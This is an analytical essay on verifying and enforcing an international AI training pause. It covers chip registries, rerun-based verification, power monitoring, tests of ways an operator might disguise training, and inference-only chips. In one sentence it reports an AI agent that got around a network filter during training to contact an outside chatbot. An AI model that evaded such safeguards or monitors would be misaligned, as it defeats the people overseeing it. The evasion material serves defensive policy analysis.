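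Many owners of the 4.5 million chips would probably register them. Some are ordinary small companies, which would do so if the law required it and the form was simple. Owners of smuggled chips would be harder to persuade, because declaring the chips would amount to a confession. The United States might have to offer them an amnesty, and China would have to admit how many restricted chips its companies hold. Both steps would be embarrassing, but without them, searching for several hundred thousand hidden chips could easily take longer than the rest of the registration work.

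## How long until monitors can tell banned training from permitted use?

A register shows where the chips are, but not what they are doing. The tools for checking that a rival's data centres are being used to answer customers' questions, and not to train a banned model, are still experimental. A rough version might take 18 months to two and a half years of serious work, and one that the United States and China could rely on might take five years.

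### Why a pause would need these tools

If people are to keep the AI services they already use, monitors will have to tell banned training from permitted use, because the chips that run today's models could also train new ones. Governments could avoid the problem by switching the chips off. David (in Somerville) (2026), who admits to not being an expert, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would let them restart. Jeremie Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI has assessed AI risks for the US government, similarly told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm confidently that China has stopped does not exist today.

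Training and inference are hard to tell apart because they involve much of the same arithmetic. In training, a chip does everything it would do in inference, then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. Monitors could see the difference by reading the chip's memory, but the owner will refuse because the memory also holds the model and the customers' data. The owner also controls whatever the machine reports about itself.

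Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to tell from permitted use, because the model's attempts at a task are inference. A cluster that only runs these attempts may look much like one that serves customers.

The monitors' workload depends on what the agreement permits. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes inference-only verification, which establishes that a cluster runs only permitted models, from training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits. Training verification is arguably harder. The MIRI draft would need both, since it allows some monitored training runs. A ban on all training in large data centres would be easier to check, but it would stop harmless work.

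Researchers could break the MIRI draft's rules even on a cluster that only does inference, by using existing models to invent better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning users' prompts and the models' answers for signs of banned research. Because inference needs few chips, scanning would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster. It would also mean reading a great many private conversations, even if software did the reading.

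Telling banned training from permitted use is the part of a pause with the least working technology. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met in California to discuss the problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' account of the meeting, acknowledges that many of the methods are not ready for large-scale use.

### The Oxford estimate

Harack, Trager and colleagues give the most direct estimate of the lead time in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025). They judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if the rules were adopted immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. They also write that such verification appears possible "within a few years".

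The two figures are compatible. Five years is the horizon they used to compare several kinds of agreement, so their answer means the tools would exist by then, perhaps sooner. But the five years begin only when governments make a serious effort, which they have not yet done. Five years from December 2026 is December 2031, more than three years after Kokotajlo's April median for an automated coder.

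Harack and colleagues deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites need monitoring too.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of compute produces much more capable models.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

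These assumptions make the conclusion more robust, but they also mean the system would take longer to build. For example, if training on scattered chips stays inefficient, inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips while they wait for better tools.

The proposed scheme has two main parts. One is simple verification hardware in every data centre. The other is a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, so that neither can see the other's secrets inside it. It would work roughly like this:

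1. A device on the network turns the data passing through it into a short string of characters, known as a cryptographic commitment. Changing the data even slightly would give a different string, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the string.
2. The inspectors keep the strings and the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later choose some records at random, and the operator loads the matching data into the neutral data centre.
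4. The neutral data centre confirms that the data match the strings, runs tests on the data and reports only whether the work obeyed the rules.

One such test is to rerun the declared work and compare the results. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design that relies on repeated reruns and physical monitoring, so that neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

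The reruns would need little computing. At a site with 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers, with each server producing one record a minute, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take just under three hours and leave about two million records. If inspectors rerun one record in 100,000, they can expect to pick about 20 from the banned run and will almost certainly pick at least one. The hard part is ensuring that the records are complete and that a rerun exposes a false one.

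Rerunning a computation may not reproduce the original result exactly, even when the operator reported it honestly. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change a model's answer. The checking software has to tolerate small differences without letting cheating go undetected. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with this problem for inference.

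Harack and colleagues also describe a version that uses "confidential computing", a feature of some existing chips that encrypts data while the chip works on it and certifies which program is running. They think it could spread quickly because the chips are already in use. *AViD Workshop 2026* is more cautious because the feature requires trust in the chip's designer, offers weak protection against sophisticated physical attacks and does not usually suit the largest models. China would have to trust Nvidia, which seems unlikely when China and the United States are already quarrelling over Nvidia's chips.

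Operators might eventually avoid reruns by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation took place as claimed without revealing the data. Producing a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the inference. Researchers have narrowed that gap over the past two years, and some now expect real-time proofs for leading models to become feasible.

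### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with an agreement, so no single method has to catch every violation.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
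| Network taps | Devices intercept data travelling between chips, and software compares it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters help estimate total computing, and trusted chips rerun samples of declared work | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
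| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what employees say | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The paper's summary gives no dates, but it describes the three layers that rely on people as needing relatively little preparation. The three technical layers can probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. For network taps, someone still has to find or design suitable devices, write software that can confirm a cluster did only what its owner claims, and build small clusters that both sides can guard.

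A pause could therefore start with whistleblowers and spies while engineers finish the rest of the monitoring system. Human sources would be most useful against a large secret project, which needs many employees to keep quiet, and less useful against a few trusted engineers who run an undeclared job overnight at a declared site.

Baker and colleagues limit their RAND paper to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's limit. Monitors that meet the RAND paper's goals could therefore still miss a run that the MIRI draft bans.

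The paper calls for research funding, pilot programmes and "red teaming", in which experts try to defeat a system before anyone relies on it. Pilots would naturally come first, then red teaming, then mass production. A government in a hurry could order the devices before testing was finished, but it might end up with thousands that don't work.

### Who is building the tools

Nobody seems to have published a total for the field's funding or staff, but both are probably small. In an August TIME article, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) refers to "a small group of engineers". The same few people appear repeatedly. Mauricio Baker of RAND led the paper on the six layers, spoke at the May workshop and co-wrote two of this autumn's studies of power monitoring. His RAND co-author Gabriel Kulp led a discussion at the same workshop. *all hands on deck to build the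 datacenter lie detector* also lists Kulp as a participant in a workshop that the Future of Life Institute initiated on how to prepare these tools.

The money available in May suited a young research field better than a construction programme. The workshop's organisers offered quick research grants, and the funder Coefficient Giving was running an incubator for people wanting to start or join organisations. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, promised $10,000 for each winning proposal, plus help finding a budget and a team.

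Political support has grown since then. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. In August, the Institute for Progress published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, in which Fist, Khan and colleagues call for faster work on verification. They are not sure that slowing AI is a good idea, so governments could presumably fund this research without first deciding whether they want a pause.

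Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two companies' projects that put equipment on real servers. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s, reruns declared work and compares the results. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded red team can attack it. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures, which makes them much better evidence than a company's own demonstration.

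Attaching devices like these to existing data centres looks feasible. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps at several levels, from the links between machines to the data centre's outside connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) concentrates on the outside connection. Tapping that connection should require far fewer devices than tapping each of 12,500 servers, but it would miss data that never leave the building.

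### What this year's tests found

Power meters are the simplest sensors, and they can help distinguish training from inference. In most large training runs, the site's power use rises and falls with each round of updates. During inference, power use depends on customers' requests and usually lacks this regular pattern.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) built a detector that follows the rhythm of a training run's power use even when it drifts. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

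They also tested eight ways an operator might disguise training. Seven failed. The eighth hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. In small-scale experiments, this disguise also required 93–267% more compute to get an equally good model.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, inspectors who tested 1,000 honest clusters every day would get about one false alarm a day, and each could turn into a diplomatic argument. The day-long test may also be too slow. At a site with 100,000 H100s, even the slowest version of the disguise would stretch a 10^24 FLOP run only from just under three hours to about ten, so the alarm might come after the model was finished.

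Sensors can also be placed closer to the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses the electric current flowing into an H200 to check what the chip is doing. The recordings include training hidden inside declared inference, which is the kind of cheating enforcers would have to catch during a pause. But they come from a single H200, so they cannot show how well the method would work across a data centre.

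Power readings are much worse at ruling out hidden work of any kind. A companion study, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), calculated how much computing could escape notice, as a share of a machine's declared capacity. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, the share was 116% in the worst case, so power readings alone ruled out nothing. A deliberate disguise could hide at least 41%. With extra powers, such as rerunning the declared work under the conditions they had observed, inspectors could reduce the hidden share to 5.9% in the best case.

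Whether 5.9% is good enough depends on the compute threshold. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5.9% is 5,900 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in about two days. They would need about six months to reach 10^26 FLOP and more than five years to reach 10^27, the highest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. A pause with a high threshold could therefore use much cruder monitors, although several sites working together would reach the threshold sooner. But a high threshold would also let companies legally train more dangerous models.

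Monitors could also use company records to tell banned training from permitted use. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log how they use all their computing and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown would cut that share from 66% to 20%. They concede that the basic version is not robust enough but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%.

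An error of that size matters little when the share is supposed to fall by 46 points, but it matters a lot in a pause, when the share going to banned training should be zero. If monitors missed 6% of the computing at a company with a million H100s, the company could use it to perform 10^24 FLOP in under five hours. These logs are better suited to the slower pacing that Amodei has called for than to a halt.

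### What the tests have not shown

None of these tests comes close to what a pause would require.

| Requirement | Closest result in 2026 | What a pause would need |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Pilots on racks of servers | Sites with 100,000 chips or more |
| Realism | Simulated power data for a whole data centre | A working site with many customers |
| Speed | 87% of disguised runs caught within a day | An alarm before the run ends |
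| Hidden computing | 5.9% of capacity, at best | About 0.03% per site, if a hidden 10^24 FLOP run is to take a year |
| Hostile testing | One government-funded red team | Tests that American and Chinese experts both accept |
| Training verification | Early research | Proof that a permitted run stayed within its limits |

The requirement for hidden computing assumes the same 100,000-chip site. The other layers could be used before power readings alone can meet that requirement, because reruns and informants would catch some of what the meters missed. But nobody has shown how well the layers work together, and a skilled cheat might find a weakness that several of them share.

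All of these tools also work only on chips that the inspectors know about.

### The steps that money cannot shorten

Extra money would help with much of the work. Several teams could develop competing devices at the same time, and governments could pay for more factories and installers. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and deploy equipment that sits outside the chip in as little as several months of focused effort.

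Building new functions into the chip would take several years, or up to eight for the most demanding ones, by Ansari's figures. Designers would have to change one of the most complicated products people make, and factories would then have to produce enough of the new chips to matter. Buyers also couldn't fully check the chips, because the known ways to examine the entire structure of an advanced chip would destroy it.

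One recent proposal would avoid much of the monitoring by changing what chips can do. In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed "inference-only" chips, which would run existing models efficiently but be impractical for training new ones. Factories would stop making chips that can train leading models, perhaps for ten years. Nautilus interviewed two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

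That would not affect the chips already in use. If owners retire 10% of them a year, about 16 million of the 20.2 million in Epoch's figure would still be running two years later. Governments could buy the old chips, but the services that run on them would then need replacement chips. Under the growth rates assumed for the registry, making 20.2 million new chips would take the world's entire output for 11 to 17 months, and production could not start until the new design was ready.

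Hostile testing is also hard to rush. Engineers can't fix a weakness until somebody finds it, and then the testers have to attack the new version. Rivals also need time to accept each other's methods. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The two governments still took until June 1990 to sign the verification rules that followed, which were for a treaty from 1974.

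For equipment outside the chip, a fast programme might spend six months on design, six to twelve on pilots and hostile tests, and another six to twelve on manufacture and installation. These are guesses, apart from the "several months" that Harack and colleagues give as a minimum. The total is 18 to 30 months, so work that began in December 2026 would finish between June 2028 and June 2029. One serious failure in the hostile tests could easily add a year.

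## Could a simpler halt start sooner?

A cruder halt could begin long before the monitoring tools are ready. A company can stop its own training within days, and the US government could probably stop training at all the leading US AI companies within weeks. But neither step would stop training in China. A halt that the US and China could both check would either cost far more or leave the existing chips running.

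| Halt | Earliest start | What it stops | Main cost | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses | Days | Whatever training it chooses | Lost ground to competitors | Weeks |
| US companies must spend all their compute on customers | Weeks, if no new law is needed | Training at the leading US companies | No better American models | About a year, unless China stops too |
| Both powers switch off most AI chips | Weeks to six months after a deal, for large known sites | Training and inference on those chips | Most AI services | Probably months |
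| Governments stop production of chips that can train models | Weeks after the chipmaking countries agree | Growth in the supply of such chips | A chip shortage until replacements arrive | Ten years or more, if both powers want it to |

The dates and durations are rough estimates.

### How fast companies have stopped

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). OpenAI says it also paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Customers kept the models they already had. OpenAI restarted the big run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later, although the testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe.

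A second pause in September was broader. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any inference in which they used tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Under that wording, ordinary chat and weaker models could continue. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

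Anthropic has made narrower pauses. On 31 August it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for several weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

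The delay probably makes very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate of two or three days from the AI Futures Project's model, though Lifland thinks that is slightly too low. Most of the work continues because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms and existing models while they wait, so a halt that covers only one stage of development can last for weeks and achieve almost nothing.

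The public also has to take Anthropic's word for the dates, though METR's team inside the company could perhaps confirm the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company released two new models that month.

Commercial pressure keeps voluntary pauses short. A company that waits may lose customers, investors and researchers to one that doesn't, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no lab can stop alone without losing ground to its rivals. A government can remove that pressure by stopping all the labs at once.

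The US government has already shown that it can act quickly. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. It apparently did so by requiring an export licence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a company that could not block foreign nationals at short notice, including those working legally in the United States, and therefore disabled the affected models for everyone. The order cut off customers but left training alone, which is the reverse of most pause proposals. Still, it shows that a company will obey an order even if that means withdrawing its main product.

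### A rule that American companies could follow now

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could slow American companies today with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time". It has four options, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. **Serve customers only.** Companies must spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, and leave idle whatever they can't use that way.
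2. **Fixed shares.** At least 70% of compute goes to customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.
3. **Older models for research.** Companies may use AI to help with AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
4. **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and companies must stay below a limit, such as 1% a month.

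The first option is the only real pause. The group sees it as a stopgap before either the second or the third. The group's ideal is the fourth, but assessors would have to put reliable numbers on a risk that nobody can yet measure well, and a government could skew the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

The customers-only rule is easy to state and leaves the companies with an income. Auditors would check that the compute was serving customers, and the first auditors could be the evaluators already inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Futures Project thinks whistleblowers alone might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

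Companies would still find ways to prepare for the next model. They might generate large amounts of training data just before the rule took effect, or have an outside "customer" generate it. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' conversations. Companies could also keep making inference more efficient, so the same chips could do more when the pause ended. But nobody could train a new leading model without openly breaking the rule.

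The second option needs more care because safety research and capability research overlap. Auditors would make companies publish all their safety results and nearly all the code, so that they wouldn't have to separate the two kinds of research. A company that used the safety share to build a better model would then be paying for research that its competitors got for free. The group would start with a small share, around 5%, and raise it once the publication rules worked. Even then, the group assumes that useful discoveries from the safety work would advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5% of compute on them.

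Amodei supports a weaker version of the third option, in which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and top-expert-level AI by three and a half to five months, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, which would delay those milestones by roughly two and four weeks, respectively, if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. These waiting periods slow development without stopping it, and the delays are far shorter than the time it would take to build an enforcement system.

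The legal start date is less certain than the technical one. The customers-only rule could probably begin within weeks if the president could act under existing powers, but it could take a year or more if Congress had to pass a new law. The AI Futures Project says some of its proposals might need approval from Congress, where the Chip Security Act has already been pending for 19 months.

The group has become more impatient. In the summer, its members disagreed about whether aggressive limits should start immediately. By December, Lifland was arguing for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate an international deal. Under this plan, if China proved determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

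### How long the United States could stop alone

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies learn from American ones, and would soon have nothing new to copy if American progress stopped. They now train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and copy or steal better algorithms.

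ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar figure by a different method. Leading American companies have access to about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is six or seven months, and the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation accounts for most of the difference.

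Both figures are uncertain. The observed lead is based on public release dates, and American companies often keep their best models private for months, so the true gap may be larger. China could also get more chips. The article's main conclusion, that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, applies to limits on compute or research methods that would still let American models improve. If they stopped improving completely, China would eventually catch up.

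Companies could still use a year to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, China might get the next American model almost as soon as it was finished. But Guest expected a treaty to take four times as long, so a domestic halt would give negotiators time for a stopgap at best, unless China stopped too.

### Why a domestic halt would not reassure a rival

A government that halts its own companies can use police, courts and fines. It can also demand their records and protect employees who report violations. That is why the customers-only rule could work with quite simple checks. Neither Washington nor Beijing has these powers in the other's country.

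The government may also violate the halt. An American auditor at OpenAI can tell Washington that OpenAI has stopped, but Beijing still wouldn't know whether Washington had ordered a secret project. If the auditors did find a violation, Washington might prefer not to disclose it. Even if China announced an identical rule the next day, each government would have only the other's word that it was complying.

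A country's false promise to halt matters most when a secret advance could quickly give it a decisive lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which tests the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the two powers, finds that an agreement holds only while each country would have time to respond to the other's secret advance. A rough check that catches a violation after a month may be good enough if building a decisive lead takes a year, but useless if it takes two weeks.

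AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that rivals could check each other without new tools. American and Chinese inspectors would get broad physical access to the leading companies and read-only access to their internal messages and work logs. With this access, inspectors would probably notice a large training project, because it involves many people and leaves many records.

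The technology is ready, but the politics look very hard. OpenAI refused to let American assessors it had invited read its internal messages, and it would surely resist harder if the assessors worked for the Chinese government. The messages would also reveal algorithms that China wants. Inspectors inside the known companies would not see a military project elsewhere.

### Switching the chips off

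A halt that rivals could verify soon might have to be much less selective. The AI Futures Project thinks that, without preparation for an international halt, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a while.

Cutting the power makes the inspectors' job far easier because they no longer have to work out what a chip is doing. But if they let a site with 100,000 H100s keep even 1% of its chips' power for lighting and security, the owner could secretly run 1,000 chips and reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about 12 days. It would be safer to cut off the server halls completely and run the lighting and security from a separate, much smaller supply.

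The first sites could shut down within weeks of a deal if trained inspectors were ready, or after about six months if not. Undeclared chips would keep running.

A switch-off would be enormously disruptive, because it would also stop everyday AI services and scientific computing on the same chips. Governments could keep some chips on for essential services, but even a tenth of the world's 20.2 million chips would be about two million, far more than a leading training run needs. Inspectors would have to watch those sites closely, using the unfinished tools that the switch-off was supposed to make unnecessary.

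I doubt such a halt would last more than a few months. Companies with idle machines and customers who had lost service would push harder each week to end it, and either side could restart its chips within hours of expelling the inspectors. The AI Futures Project also worries that if an agreement left a lot of compute unused and then collapsed, AI progress could be very fast. A switch-off makes most sense as a way to pause both sides while engineers install a better system.

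### Stopping the supply of new chips

Governments could instead leave existing chips on and halt production of new ones. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that this would be simple and would need fairly little monitoring because there are so few suppliers. Factories could still make phone chips, which differ enough from AI chips for inspectors to tell them apart. *AI breakout time* adds that governments could start with a single company, ASML, whose most advanced chipmaking machines cost around $400 million each, which makes them much easier to trace than individual AI chips.

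An order to stop making AI chips could take effect within weeks if the chipmaking countries agreed, but by itself it would not stop any training. William Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. The world already has about 200 times that many chips, so a production halt has to come with some control over existing chips.

Stopping the production of new compute would help most with a pause that had already begun. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that if compute keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. Stopping production would remove that risk, so the pause could stay stable for longer.

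### The hardwired pause

The most developed plan of this kind is the October proposal for inference-only chips, which Fithian, Wesley Holliday and their colleagues call a "hardwired pause". It goes beyond a production halt by having the factories make these chips instead.

1. Governments stop the production of chips that can train leading models.
2. They find and register the vast majority of existing chips, and set them up so that training on them is difficult.
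3. Factories switch to inference-only chips, which could be limited to approved models.
4. As the new chips arrive, governments phase out the old ones.

The result would be a pause of about ten years in which people could keep using AI. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed that Mint ran in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say it could last longer, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They would allow a few internationally run "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work that others could inspect.

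Versions of the new chips already exist. The startup Taalas has etched a complete model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, into a chip that can run no other. Taalas says the chip is 74 times faster than Nvidia's H200, although nobody had independently tested this when AI Central's *Hardwired* described it. Llama 3.1 8B is far smaller than today's leading models, and a larger model would presumably have to be spread over many such chips. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw in that model, the owner might have to replace them all. A pause would make these chips a better investment, because new models currently make them obsolete quickly.

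Less specialised chips are easier to build, but it is harder to be sure they can't be used for training. Scher and Thiergart note that someone has already trained a model on Amazon's Inferentia, a chip designed for inference. Designers would have to make future chips deliberately bad at training, which Scher and Thiergart expect to take one to four years. Making enough of them to replace the existing stock would take another 11 to 17 months at the production rates assumed earlier. If design began in December 2026, the replacement would finish between late 2028 and spring 2032.

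Until then the pause would depend on monitoring the old chips. Waiting for them to wear out would take too long. If owners retired 10% a year, about seven million would still be running after ten years, enough for 70 runs the size of Astra's. Governments would have to pay owners to give up the remaining chips or force them to.

Inference-only chips could also still help train models through reinforcement learning. They could produce a model's attempts at tasks, and a few hidden old chips could use the results to update the model. Limiting the new chips to approved models would make this harder but not impossible, since an approved model might be good enough to supply the data.

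Fithian argues that cheating would be hard to hide because advancing the frontier takes a very large project. He says training a model significantly better than Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips months or years, and their owner would have to convince the world that it was using them for something else. He told Nautilus that all of China has less computing hardware than OpenAI.

That argument is persuasive for a pause meant only to prevent models better than today's. At the speeds assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s running for five months would perform about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI draft's limit. Checks good enough for the hardwired pause would therefore miss most runs that the MIRI draft bans. Anyone who thinks today's models are already too dangerous would want the stricter limit.

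The halt would also become less secure over the ten years. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, the estimate MIRI's drafters cite, then after ten years two chips could do what takes 100,000 today. Progress should be slower during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips to experiment on. But even if the requirement fell by only a third each year, about 1,700 chips would be enough by the end, and a project of that size is much easier to hide.

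The plan's largest assumption is that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other has. The researchers study only this case. Holliday told Nautilus that a unilateral American pause might encourage China to join, but the full ten years requires both countries. If China did not consent, the chipmaking countries could slow its AI industry a great deal by cutting off supplies, though Fithian thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

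China may dislike the deal, which would require it to stop adding training chips while it was far behind and to shelve its attempt to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. In return, the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead. According to the op-ed in Mint, the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolies unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Most of those companies would probably be American, so China might insist that its own models be approved too.

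## Does delay make a pause harder to enforce?

Delay probably makes a pause harder to enforce, although it could make one easier to agree on. All the halts above rely on leading models needing many chips. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer, and once somebody has trained a dangerous one, no government can be sure of getting rid of it. How much a year's delay would weaken enforcement depends mostly on how quickly the number of chips needed falls, and estimates of that rate differ enormously.

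### Which changes governments could undo

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later wanted to. He works at MIRI and assumes rules like those in the MIRI draft. He lists fifteen developments that could make such rules unworkable and rates how easily each could be reversed.

| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
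|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cheats learn to fool the monitors | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new ones | – |
| Compute thresholds | – | Training works across many small sites; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep getting more efficient; new kinds of AI need far less training |
| Dangerous models | – | – | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one spreads and runs without human help |
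| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | – |

Most of the reversible problems are political choices. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind after a serious accident. If the monitoring tools fail, the two sides can still disconnect the chips and let inspectors confirm it. The problems in the last column mostly involve knowledge or software, which people can copy for almost nothing.

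Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because its owner could not prove to a rival country that every copy was gone, even if it were true. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also spreads copies across many machines and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Chips are easier to recover than software, but the number in circulation is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. If 1% of them went missing, the loss would equal 20,000 H100s. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it started, so a long public negotiation could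 make chips harder to find.

His case is weakest on politics. He expects AI companies to lobby harder as they grow, and the public to resist losing services it relies on. Both are plausible, but Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI. More capable AI makes people more afraid of it as well as more dependent on it. The most damaging political change would be a war between the United States and China, which could rule out talks and push both countries to build stronger AI.

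### Why the deadline comes before AGI

Barnett wants governments to act before a company trains a model that can automate AI research. He counts such a model as "catastrophically dangerous", even though it might be harmless in most people's hands. He uses the term for any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that would, or be modified to do either.

A model of this kind would weaken several parts of a pause. Training it might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it would take only a few, so inspectors would have to police clusters too small to find reliably. Limits on research would also be much less effective, because they depend on watching a fairly small number of human experts. And the model's discoveries could make its successors cheaper to train.

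Companies would have strong reasons to build it anyway, since automated research is valuable and less obviously dangerous than, say, a model that designs pathogens. Some of the forecasts above put this milestone in 2027.

Researchers disagree about how sudden the change would be. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if AI can keep improving its own software, a shortage of hardware would not stop it from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past research that found the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. If that continues, an automated researcher on a few hidden chips would make slow progress, while one inside a large company would have enough compute to avoid this problem.

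### From 100,000 chips to 10,000

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. If it falls by a factor of *g* a year, and a training run always lasts equally long, the number of chips it needs after *t* years is

*N = N₀ / gᵗ*

where *N₀* is the number it needs today. A tenfold fall therefore takes 1 / log₁₀(*g*) years. A run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about 2.1 years at the low rate and in about seven months at the high one. Counted from December 2026, that is January 2029 or July 2027.

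Satellites may miss a data centre that uses less than about 10 megawatts, which is roughly the power that 10,000 H100-equivalents use. So within a few years, or possibly months, a training run that now needs a conspicuous site could fit into one that satellites may miss.

That detection limit is rough because Koopmanschap and Barten took it from a single study, in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the data centres in the study were not deliberately hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

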